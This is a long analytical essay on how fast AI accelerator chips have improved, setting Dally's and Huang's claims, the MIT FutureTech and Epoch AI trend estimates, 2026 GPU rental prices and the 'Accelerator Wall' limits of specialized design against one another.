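CPUs have much more overhead than GPUs. Dally gives 250 picojoules per instruction for one ARM processor, while the circuit that adds two 16-bit integers uses 0.032 picojoules. Much of the difference goes into guessing which instructions will come next, which GPUs do not do. This explains a large part of the advantage of special-purpose chips, and also why a GPU with matrix instructions can be nearly as efficient as a chip that only does matrix operations. *Heeding Huang’s Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, quotes Dally as saying that GPUs can now be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" and remain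 programmable.

### What sparsity requires

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them hardly changes the output. In principle, a chip could skip multiplying by them. Dally says he spent four or five years looking for a good way to do this. It is difficult because scattered zeros break up the regular flow of numbers that makes matrix hardware efficient.

Nvidia's solution, which first appeared in the A100, is to require at least two of every four consecutive weights to be zero, a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. The developer sets the middle two to zero and trains the network a little more so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss. The chip then stores only 0.9 and 0.6, along with their positions, 1 and 4. It selects the inputs in the same positions and does two multiplications instead of four.

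The doubling therefore depends on preparing the network first. An ordinary trained network has many small weights but few that are exactly zero, so it gains nothing. Even a network with half its weights at zero may not qualify, because if the zeros fell at random, 5 out of 16 groups of four weights would have fewer than the required two. The procedure also starts from a trained network, so it suits inference better than training.

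Del Sozzo and colleagues report speeds with and without sparsity because the gain from sparsity depends on the data. US export rules for AI chips count only the speed without it. It is unclear how many models in use are sparse in this way. For all other models, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second, about 500 times the K20X's.

### What the process factor counts

StatNano (2023), a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists the factor of 2.5 under "Moore's Law". Dally labels it "process" and explains in the 2026 lecture that he measured it by performance per watt, which improved threefold from 28nm to 4nm. He points out that the spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by a factor of slightly less than three, rather than the seven implied by the node names.

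If wire spacing shrinks threefold in both directions, about nine times as many components fit in the same area. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as the K20X, which has about 7 billion. The H100's larger die explains only a small part of this increase.

The factor of 2.5 thus measures how much faster a given design runs on the newer node at the same power, but not whether the design would fit on the older node. At the K20X's density, 80 billion transistors would cover more than 6,000 mm², while the largest possible die is about 800 mm². Denser transistors provided most of the space for the tensor cores and the memories that supply them with numbers.

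Google's first TPU was a 28nm chip like the K20X, so it shows roughly how much design could improve performance without denser transistors. Its peak of 92 trillion operations per second was 23 times the K20X's, on a smaller die. The H100's 8-bit peak without sparsity is 22 times the TPU's. The TPU and the H100 both multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers, so the two largest causes on Dally's list explain little of this second gain.

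The node, die size and power did change, with power rising from 75 watts to 700. Per watt, the H100 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the TPU, which is close to Dally's 2.5 and suggests that he is about right on energy. The rest of the 22-fold gain came from using about nine times as much power. To use that power, the H100 needed many more arithmetic units and therefore more transistors. The comparison is rough because the TPU handled only inference, while the H100 uses part of its area and power for longer number formats and other kinds of work.

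Higher power is also missing from Dally's list. Dally reports that efficiency rose 1,250-fold from the K20X to the B200 while speed rose 5,000-fold, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power. The second die accounts for one doubling of power. The other must be included in one or more of the remaining factors, which multiply to 2,400. If none of them included extra power, efficiency would have risen 2,400-fold.

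In 2020 the journalist Joel Hruska argued that Huang's law cannot exist independently of Moore's Law. The Chip Letter replied that Huang's law depends only partly on Moore's Law, and that without Moore's Law the gains would have been slower but still dramatic. The TPU's 23-fold gain on an unchanged node supports this reply. But engineers could make that gain only once, and the next 22-fold gain depended heavily on having more transistors.

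### Why the gains cannot be divided uniquely

Better data could not completely settle how much of the thousandfold gain came from smaller transistors, because the gains from different sources depend on each other.

Suppose a chip has room for four blocks of circuitry, each of which does one unit of work per second. A new manufacturing node makes room for eight blocks. Engineers also invent a matrix unit that makes a block eight times as productive, but three blocks must then hold the memory that supplies it with data.

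| | Old node, 4 blocks | New node, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Matrix design | 1 × 8 = 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 |

With both changes, the chip is ten times as fast. If the new node comes first, it doubles the speed, and the matrix design then multiplies it by five. If the matrix design comes first, it doubles the speed, and the new node then multiplies it by five. Both accounts are correct. The geometric mean of the two gives each change a factor of about 3.2, but this is a convention, and no measurement could show that it is the true share.

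Dally roughly treats the new node as coming first. He considers what smaller transistors would do for a given design and credits the rest of the gains to better design. Someone who instead started with the H100's design and took away the newer node would credit the node with much more, because most of the chip would no longer fit.

The two largest factors in Dally's list depend on each other in the same way. The next table shows the estimated energy of one multiply-add in picojoules, based on his 45nm figures and the same 30 picojoules of overhead per instruction throughout.

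| | One multiply-add per instruction | 64 per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 34.6 | 5.1 |
| 8-bit integer | 30.3 | 0.8 |

With one multiply-add per instruction, switching to 8-bit integers saves only 12% of the energy, because nearly all of it goes into overhead. Once matrix instructions spread the overhead over 64 multiply-adds, the same switch cuts energy by a factor of 6.6. The two changes together cut energy 45-fold in either order, but the order determines how much of the saving is attributed to each. The number format accounts for a factor of 1.1 if it changes first and 6.6 if it changes second, which leaves a factor of 39 or 6.8 for matrix instructions.

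Attributing only a factor of 2.5 out of 1,000 to Moore's Law is one defensible way to divide the credit, but it is not a prediction of how AI chips would have performed without smaller transistors. They would probably have been much more than 2.5 times slower, though how much slower depends on what Nvidia's engineers would have done with the space they had.

### Should shorter number formats count?

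Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT FutureTech criticise Huang's law for comparing speeds in different number formats. The version that Huang presented in 2024 runs from the P100, at 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, to the B200, at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity. This is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. In FP16 alone, the highest growth rate they find for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs is 73% a year, also with sparsity. They conclude that the rate given by Huang's law is nearly double the true one. They also object that the law is based on only five GPUs.

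Number formats seem to explain a little over half of this gap. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the B200 would reach about 5,000 trillion FP16 operations per second with sparsity, which is still growth of about 100% a year from the P100. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of chips and years. The P100 was the last GPU in Dally's series without tensor cores, so a comparison that starts there includes the full speedup from adding them, while Del Sozzo and colleagues average over 102 GPUs released since 2007.

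Their own series has the same problem in one place. It uses FP32 speeds for GPUs made before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, and so includes one change of format. They acknowledge this, and the choice is reasonable, since users of 16-bit numbers actually got those speeds.

The obvious reply to their objection is that people do run neural networks in shorter formats. If a network answers as well with 8 bits as with 16, its user benefits from the higher speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that FP8 and FP4 matter for AI. According to Merritt, the H100 switches between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as it runs a network. StatNano adds that only certain parts of large language models can use 8 bits and that the H100 needs two versions of FP8, one with more precision and one with more range.

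Four bits are harder, because they can represent only 16 different values. Dally says in The Next Platform that simply going from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously". Nvidia found two ways to limit the damage:

- **Separate scales:** Each group of 16 numbers gets its own 8-bit scale factor, so that the available values cover only the range that the group needs. This raises the average length to 4.5 bits per number.
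- **Clipping:** Most weights lie near zero and a few are much larger. Rounding the large ones down to a limit leaves more of the 16 values for the rest. Dally says that with the best limit, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6 would otherwise be.

Nvidia tested inference on BERT-Base, a small language model, and found that 4-bit integers with separate scales were as accurate as 8-bit integers and FP32. Training is more demanding, and the H100's mix of formats suggests that a network rarely runs entirely at the full speed of the shortest format.

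The reply is therefore a successful defence of Huang's law as a description of the past, at least for networks that tolerate the shorter formats, but it does not support extending the rate of 138% a year into the future. Going from FP16 to FP4 took two halvings, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

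## How fast are AI chips improving, and by which measure?

The peak speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs has doubled about every 1.4 years since 2007, faster than the two years of Moore's Law. But the GPUs have become much more expensive, and speed per dollar has doubled only about every two years. By one estimate, speed per dollar grew faster than that from 2023 to 2025, though most of the difference may come from 4-bit arithmetic. In 2026 rents for AI chips rose sharply, so people who rented the same chip as before got less computing for their money.

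Anything that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year (a factor of √2). That rate is a useful point of comparison for the measures below, but not a test of Moore's Law itself, which is about transistor counts.

### Speed per chip, per dollar and per watt

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They assumed that each quantity grows exponentially:

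speed = *α* × e^(*βt*)

Here *t* is the year, and *α* and *β* are constants. The logarithm of speed rises linearly with slope *β*, which ordinary regression can estimate. Yearly growth is e^*β* − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *β*. For FP16 speed across all 102 GPUs, *β* is about 0.484, so speed grows by 62.3% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

They repeated this for a smaller set of 18 GPUs, roughly one per year. These had the highest average peak speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64 among the GPUs with a known price. The table leaves out the gain from sparsity.

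| | Top GPU of each year: growth | Doubling time (years) | All GPUs: growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 1.32 | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| FP32 speed | 57.8% | 1.52 | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.39 | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power rating | 8.6% | 8.45 | 4.6% | about 15 |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 37.5% | 2.18 | 40.8% | 2.03 |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55.4% | 1.57 | 55.2% | 1.58 |

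Speed per chip grew much faster than the yardstick in both sets. The C870 of 2007 peaked at 0.35 trillion operations per second, and the B300 of 2025 peaks at 2,250 trillion in FP16, about 6,400 times as many. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 512. The growth rate depends heavily on the number format, however. FP64 speed in the top GPUs grew by 41.2% a year, almost exactly the yardstick, and it has fallen since the H100 came out in 2022.

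The per-dollar rate for the top GPUs is calculated from the rows above it. Each year speed grew by a factor of 1.687 and price by a factor of 1.227, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.687 / 1.227 = 1.375, or 37.5%. (Subtracting the percentages would give 46%, which would wrongly put the result above the Moore's Law rate.) A buyer of Nvidia's best GPU therefore got slightly less improvement per dollar than Moore's Law would suggest, even though the GPU's speed grew much faster.

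The shortfall is small and depends on whether one adjusts for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not. If general inflation averaged 2.5% a year, adjusting for it would raise the rate to about 41%, equal to the yardstick.

Across all GPUs, speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, also about level with the yardstick. This figure covers only the 68 GPUs with price data. The wider set does better per dollar than the top GPUs because the top GPUs are the most expensive and their prices rose fastest. In FP32, speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 31.3% a year across all GPUs.

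Speed per chip overstates progress because a single chip can now contain two dies, with a correspondingly higher price and power rating. Dividing speed by price or power corrects for this.

Speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar because power ratings rose slowly. The ratings of the top GPUs rose from about 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The trend for all GPUs is less informative, because a standard plug-in card can receive only about 300 watts without special power supplies or cabling, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The ratings are also imperfect measures of power use, since a GPU can briefly draw more than its rating. In addition, a GPU can sustain the clock speed on which its advertised peak speed is based only for a limited time.

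These trends describe only Nvidia, though it is very dominant. AMD's best GPU of 2025, the MI355X, was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at FP16 but had 1.27 times its power rating, so it was about 12% slower per watt. In 2017, Nvidia's best GPU was about five times as fast as AMD's.

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots peak speed against peak power for more than a hundred commercial products, from chips that detect spoken commands using less than a watt to systems that draw several kilowatts. The survey does not estimate a growth rate, but it rates GPUs as medium in operations per watt and chips built around large multiplier grids, such as TPUs, as high. The more efficient chips take longer to reprogram, since software must lay out the whole network on the chip in advance. Reuther and colleagues also note that a 12nm chip from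 Groq often outperforms chips made on newer nodes. A trend fitted to Nvidia's GPUs alone would miss such differences.

### What the average dollar bought

A list of GPUs gives the same weight to a chip that sold in the millions as to one that hardly anyone bought. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead estimated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It covered 24 chips from six companies and calculated:

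performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold / total spending on them

Price-performance grew by 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which includes the 41% a year that corresponds to doubling every two years, so the data are also consistent with that slower pace. Without the inflation adjustment, the estimate is 45%.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The H100, which took over most spending in 2023, was much faster than the A100 but also much more expensive, so at first it gave only about 27% more performance per dollar. Growth sped up when buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. The table uses Epoch AI's figures. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, the H20 is a slower chip Nvidia made for China, and Trainium2 is Amazon's chip.

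| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, April–June 2024 | Share of spending, October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| H100 and H200 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 70% | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 0% | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 0% | 53% |
| Trainium2 | 4.2 to 4.4 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 0% | 3% |
| Others | 1.6, later 2.4 | 19% | 15% |
| Average over all spending | | 0.98 | 2.32 |

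The average rose by a factor of 2.4 in a year and a half, and nearly all of the increase came from a single change of chip generation. A rate fitted to three years with one such jump depends heavily on where the period starts and ends. From the first quarter of the series to the last, performance per dollar grew from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² units, or only about 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because most of the growth came late.

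### What counts as performance

These figures are in bit-operations per second, which Epoch AI calculates by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's peak without sparsity is about 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8. Both come to about 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so quoting the shorter format doesn't make the chip look faster. This avoids the main problem with Huang's law, which is that it mixes number formats.

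The institute illustrates the long-term trend with two Nvidia chips. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Doubling every two years would have multiplied performance per dollar by 23 over the same period.

However, the measure removes the gain from shorter formats only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. That is the usual case, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, the GPU in the GB300, is an exception:

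| B300 format | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Trillion bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| FP4 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 |

The P100 performs roughly 20 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 320 trillion bit-operations. By its FP8 figure, the B300 would be only about 110 times as fast, so the factor of 200 must be based on its FP4 speed. At 110 times the speed and 5.5 times the price, performance per dollar would have grown by a factor of 20, slightly less than the yardstick's 23.

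The GB300 has a large effect on the recent trend because it received more than half of all spending in late 2025. Counting it at its FP8 speed, with the rest of the data unchanged, lowers the trend fitted over the same 12 quarters from 49% a year to about 40%. The higher figure is fairer for companies that serve models in 4 bits than for those that train in 8 or 16 bits, which do not get the extra speed.

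### Why the estimates differ

Published rates range from about 20% to more than 60% a year, and much of this spread comes from what people chose to measure.

| Estimate | Chips | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs and other processors of all kinds | Speed per dollar | about 21% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | over 170 AI chips | FP16 speed | 36% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs | FP16 speed | 62% |
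| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 18 top Nvidia GPUs | FP16 speed per dollar | 37.5% |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-operations per second per dollar | 49% |

The oldest of these estimates is mainly of historical interest. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported for the research project AI Impacts that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop now took about twelve. Annual growth in performance per dollar had therefore slowed from 78% to 21%. Grace used the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a collection of benchmark results, found conflicting numbers throughout, and called the conclusion tentative. Tensor cores arrived only that year, so the data could not reflect their effect on AI.

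The gap between 36% and 62% is more instructive, because both figures are for FP16 speed per chip. The lower one comes from Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference:

- **Sample:** Epoch AI's dataset includes any chip that someone used to train a notable model or that its maker clearly intended for machine learning. This brings in many chips that few AI developers use, and each one counts as much as an H100.
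- **Tensor cores:** Epoch AI followed ordinary cores and tensor cores as separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor core speed as soon as a GPU has it, so their trend includes the jump between the two.

The combined series seems better for measuring how fast neural networks can run. Tensor cores take up chip space that ordinary cores could have used, and AI developers did benefit from the jump in speed. But the jump happened only once, so it should count for less in a forecast than in a description of the past.

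The two groups differ less on speed per dollar. The older Epoch AI estimates were 30% a year in both FP16 and FP32, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41% in FP16 and 31% in FP32. They also discuss work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given speed fell by about 24% a year. That is equivalent to speed per dollar rising by about 32% a year, since 1 / 0.76 = 1.32.

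Prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Nvidia usually does not announce a retail price for its best datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues look for a price at launch. Epoch AI uses reported deals and statements by executives to try to establish what buyers were paying when a chip began to ship in volume. It then uses that price throughout the chip's life for nearly every chip. It makes an exception for the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If a chip's price falls after launch, its performance per dollar improves more than the estimates show.

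Performance per dollar also depends on whose profit the price includes. Companies that buy from Nvidia pay its margin. Google has mostly used its TPUs itself or rented them out, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This largely explains why the TPU v6e seems to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If the margin on the GB300 is similar, the chip costs about a quarter of its price to produce. Using that cost instead of the price would make its performance per dollar about four times as high, or around 9 on the scale where the TPU scores 5.9. This comparison slightly favors Nvidia, because Google's costs include its partners' margin, but it suggests that Google's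 advantage comes more from what it pays than from how good the chip is.

Price-performance can therefore change without any change in technology. If Nvidia cut its margin from 75% to 50% while its costs stayed the same, the price of its chips would halve and performance per dollar would double. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a lower margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter. Margins also shrink when parts such as memory become more expensive, so this forecast doesn't necessarily mean cheaper chips.

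Finally, all the trends, except part of Grace's, are based on theoretical peak performance. If a new chip has twice the peak of the old one, but programs reach 40% of it instead of 50%, they run only 1.6 times as fast. If computing speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth, such losses could become more common, and real progress would be slower than the trends. Better software has the opposite effect, because it lets programs reach more of the peak.

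### What happened to prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still reports that performance per dollar is improving by 49% a year. But the underlying data end in December 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are not yet complete, so they don't show whether the trend continued in 2026.

The little evidence on purchase prices does not suggest that they have fallen. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, while Epoch AI's price for 2025 was $26,000. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making them look expensive to buy, and resellers' prices for single cards are probably higher than what large customers pay. Still, one would expect a four-year-old chip to have become much cheaper.

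Far more evidence is available on rents, and nearly all of it shows an increase. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At its FP16 peak, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a dollar bought about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in October and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in March, 28% fewer on the same chip.

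Most people in the market had expected the opposite, since Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for running models, especially AI agents that work through many steps, and to more expensive memory. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators then delayed or dropped new installations. The firm sells market data and helps to arrange rentals, so it is not a neutral observer, but other sources agree on the direction:

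- **Actual rentals:** By mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.
- **List prices:** Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports. An H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50.
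- **Amazon:** Its price for an H100 reserved in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

The same chip thus rented for less than $3 to almost $6 an hour in October, depending on the provider and the contract. Comparing a contract price from one year with a list price from the next can therefore show a misleading trend. SemiAnalysis adds that providers often leave list prices unchanged for months while the share of chips being rented changes, so list prices tend to lag behind the market.

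Even reports of the same data disagree. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published GPU rent figures from the data company Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase in rents since January at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian news report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54%. It also reports that in the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level. SemiAnalysis reported rising contract prices in those months, so short-term and contract rents seem to have moved in opposite directions for a while.

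Rental prices rose for some older chips and fell for others. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the list prices of 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for chips from before 2020. For the newest group, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the group now includes the B300, which did not exist in 2024.

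Rents also determine how the gain from a better chip is split between its owner and the people who rent it. The investor Tunguz reports that a B200 cost $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March, only $0.28 more than an H200. By late April it cost $4.95, which was $1.80 more than an H200. A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H200 in FP16, so it gave nearly twice as many operations per dollar in March but only about 1.4 times as many in late April. Somebody who rented an H200 in March and switched to a B200 in late April would have got slightly fewer operations per dollar than before, and the whole gain from the faster chip would have gone to its owner.

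Rents rose because demand for chips grew faster than supply, and they could fall again when more chips become available. Until then, a company that rents chips can pay more for the same amount of computing even as each new generation does more per dollar of its purchase price.

How much performance per dollar improves for buyers in 2026 will depend mostly on Rubin, Nvidia's new platform. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware, which is less than a fifth of Nvidia's datacenter revenue for that quarter. Buyers still spent most of their money on older products, so Rubin cannot yet have raised average performance per dollar by much. Rubin's FP4 peak for training is 2.5 times the B300's FP4 speed, and it arrived about 16 months later. At the trend rate of 49% a year, performance per dollar should grow by a factor of 1.7 in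 that time. Rubin would therefore keep up with the trend if it costs no more than about one and a half times as much as the B300.

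## Can special-purpose chips keep improving if transistors do not?

If transistors stopped improving, special-purpose chips could probably still get better for some years, but more slowly. Designers can usually make a given improvement only once, and many of the largest past gains also needed more transistors. A more specialized chip can bring another large gain, but new models may soon make it obsolete.

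### How to separate design from transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), tried to measure how much of the progress of special-purpose chips, or accelerators, comes from design. They define:

chip specialization return = total gain / gain from the chip's physical properties

The physical properties are mainly the number of transistors, their switching speed and their power use. If a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone would have made it 8 times as fast, the return has grown by a factor of 1.5. The return covers everything else that people changed, including circuit design, software and algorithms.

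The difficult part is to work out what the transistors alone would give. Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted curves to them. One curve estimates the number of transistors from the die area in square millimetres and the node in nanometres:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (area / node²)^0.877

The exponent is below 1 because larger chips are more complex, which makes them harder for designers to fill completely. For a 5nm chip of 800 mm², the formula gives about 100 billion transistors. The H100, which came out three years after the paper, has 80 billion on a die of about that size, so the estimate was somewhat high but reasonable.

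In the model, the power budget also limits how many transistors can be active. Without that limit, an 800 mm² chip at 5nm could do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a 25 mm² chip at 45nm. With a budget of 800 watts, it could do only about 300 times as much.

Transistors account for much more of the improvement under this method than in Dally's breakdown, because the method includes the number of transistors as well as the energy they save.

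### What four kinds of chip gained from design

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the model to four tasks. The FPGAs in the last two rows are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture.

| Chips | Measure | Total gain | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Bitcoin miners | Speed per mm² | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| GPUs | Frames per second in games | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
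| Dedicated video decoders | Pixels per second | up to 64 times | below 1 for the fastest |
| FPGAs running AlexNet | Operations per second | about 24 times | up to 6 times |
| FPGAs running VGG-16 | Operations per second | about 9 times | up to 6 times |

Bitcoin mining means computing one fixed function repeatedly, so there are few ways to improve the circuit. Dedicated miners became about 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307, and other improvements contributed a factor of about 1.7. At one point, manufacturers moved from a 110nm node to a 28nm node in 15 months, much faster than the pace of Moore's Law. One algorithmic trick, ASICBoost, provided a one-time gain of 20%.

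The GPU results come from 24 popular games. The first GPU design on a new node usually got less out of its transistors than the last design on the old node, and later designs caught up. Over the whole period, these losses and gains nearly cancelled out. Nvidia's 16nm Pascal design had about the same specialization return as the 65nm Tesla design. Designers had to find uses for many more transistors just to keep the return constant.

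The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest one, and its transistors were also faster. The gain in decoding speed was smaller than the model predicts from these two differences, so the chip's return was below 1.

Neural networks were the exception. Researchers were still finding better ways to run AlexNet and VGG-16, image-recognition networks from 2012 and 2014. Some used the Winograd transform, which computes the same result with fewer multiplications. But the fastest designs were faster because they used more of the FPGA, and their return was no higher than that of slower designs.

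The largest gains from design came when people moved to a new kind of chip. The best dedicated Bitcoin miner was about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as a CPU, but only about 600 times as fast as the first dedicated miner. The move from CPUs to dedicated chips, by way of GPUs and FPGAs, therefore increased speed per square millimetre about 1,000 times. After that, nearly all progress came from transistors. Google's first TPU fits the same pattern. It achieved its large gain without a newer process node, while later chips needed far more transistors to repeat that gain.

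### Why design gains run out

In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff give three reasons why returns level off. Some tasks are so simple and fixed that there is little to optimise. Others gain mostly from adding parallel units, which need more transistors. And once engineers have studied a task for decades, their designs become very similar. These properties also make a task suitable for a special-purpose chip, so the best candidates may be the first to run out of improvements.

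*The Accelerator Wall* also looks at the theoretical limits of three techniques:

- **Simplification:** Designers leave out circuits that the task does not need. They can do this only until nothing unnecessary is left.
- **Partitioning:** They split the work among parallel units. This stops helping once there is a unit for every calculation that can run at the same time.
- **Heterogeneity:** They build special circuits for particular steps. In the extreme case, the chip stores the answer to every possible input and only has to look it up. For multiplying two 4-bit numbers, the table needs 256 entries. For two 32-bit numbers, it needs 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

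Fuchs and Wentzlaff then simulated chips for 16 programs, from sorting to image processing, on nodes from 45nm to 5nm. Partitioning contributed most to speed and newer nodes contributed most to energy efficiency, and both depend on transistors.

Finally, they estimated how much further each kind of chip could improve before transistors stopped shrinking, which industry forecasts then expected to happen at 5nm. They drew a curve through the best existing chips and extended it to the best chip that 5nm would allow. The higher estimates assume that performance grows in proportion to a chip's physical capability, and the lower ones assume that it grows only with the logarithm of that capability.

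| Chips | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 3 to 130 times | 1.2 to 14 times |
| GPUs running games | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 2.1 to 3.4 times | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
| Bitcoin miners | 2 to 20 times | 1.4 to 5 times |

These figures include the benefit of moving to 5nm, so they overstate what design alone could add after scaling ends. The 130-fold estimate for video decoders also assumes a chip with ten times the power of any in the sample. The proportional curve generally fitted the speed data better, and the logarithmic curve fitted the efficiency data better. Using the better-fitting curve for each would put the neural-network estimates at about 3.4 times for speed and 2.7 times for efficiency.

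The forecast of when scaling would end was wrong, since Nvidia now makes Rubin on a 3nm node. Those transistors may not be cheaper, though. Hindustan Times' *The future of chipmaking looks more like Manhattan than Silicon Valley* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that in 2024 a transistor on TSMC's 3nm process cost about 40% more than one on its 5nm process. However, the argument about design does not depend on when scaling ends.

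### Did returns level off in deep learning?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return for neural networks to level off as the field matured. Their data on these networks cover only FPGAs and only four years, ending in early 2018, when Nvidia had just introduced tensor cores. Nvidia's later GPUs provide a rough test of that expectation.

The table shows each GPU's peak FP16 speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, divided by its number of transistors. The speeds of the A100, H100 and B200 come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

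| GPU | Transistors (billions) | FP16 speed | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| V100 (2017) | 21 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 54 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 990 | 12.4 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 |

Speed per transistor jumped twice, in 2017 because of tensor cores and in 2022 partly because of more powerful tensor cores. At other times, speed grew about as fast as the number of transistors, or slightly more slowly. From the V100 to the B200, FP16 speed grew 18-fold while the number of transistors grew tenfold, so speed per transistor grew only 1.8-fold.

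The full method in *The Accelerator Wall* also adjusts for clock speed and power, which would make that factor even smaller. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so some of the gain came from using more power.

Counting shorter number formats makes the returns look much better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count them, since they list the first TPU's 8-bit arithmetic as an example of simplification. The B200's FP4 peak of about 10,000 trillion operations per second is 80 times the V100's FP16 peak, or 8 times as much per transistor. Rubin then raised FP4 training speed per transistor by another factor of 2.2.

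Progress in 16-bit arithmetic did plateau as expected, apart from one jump, but deep learning as a whole kept gaining because researchers found that networks could work with lower precision. Bitcoin mining does not allow this kind of new idea, since a miner has to compute its function exactly. Still, the move to lower precision supports the claim that design gains do not recur, because number formats cannot get much shorter than 4 bits.

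### Can a new design on an old node beat a newer chip?

Sankaralingam's *Defying Moore* (2025) is more optimistic about design. It estimates that moving from a 12nm node to a 3nm node makes typical deep learning programs at most 2.9 times as fast, not the 8 times one might expect from three generations of doubling. It also argues that a better design at 12nm could beat Nvidia's A100 and H100.

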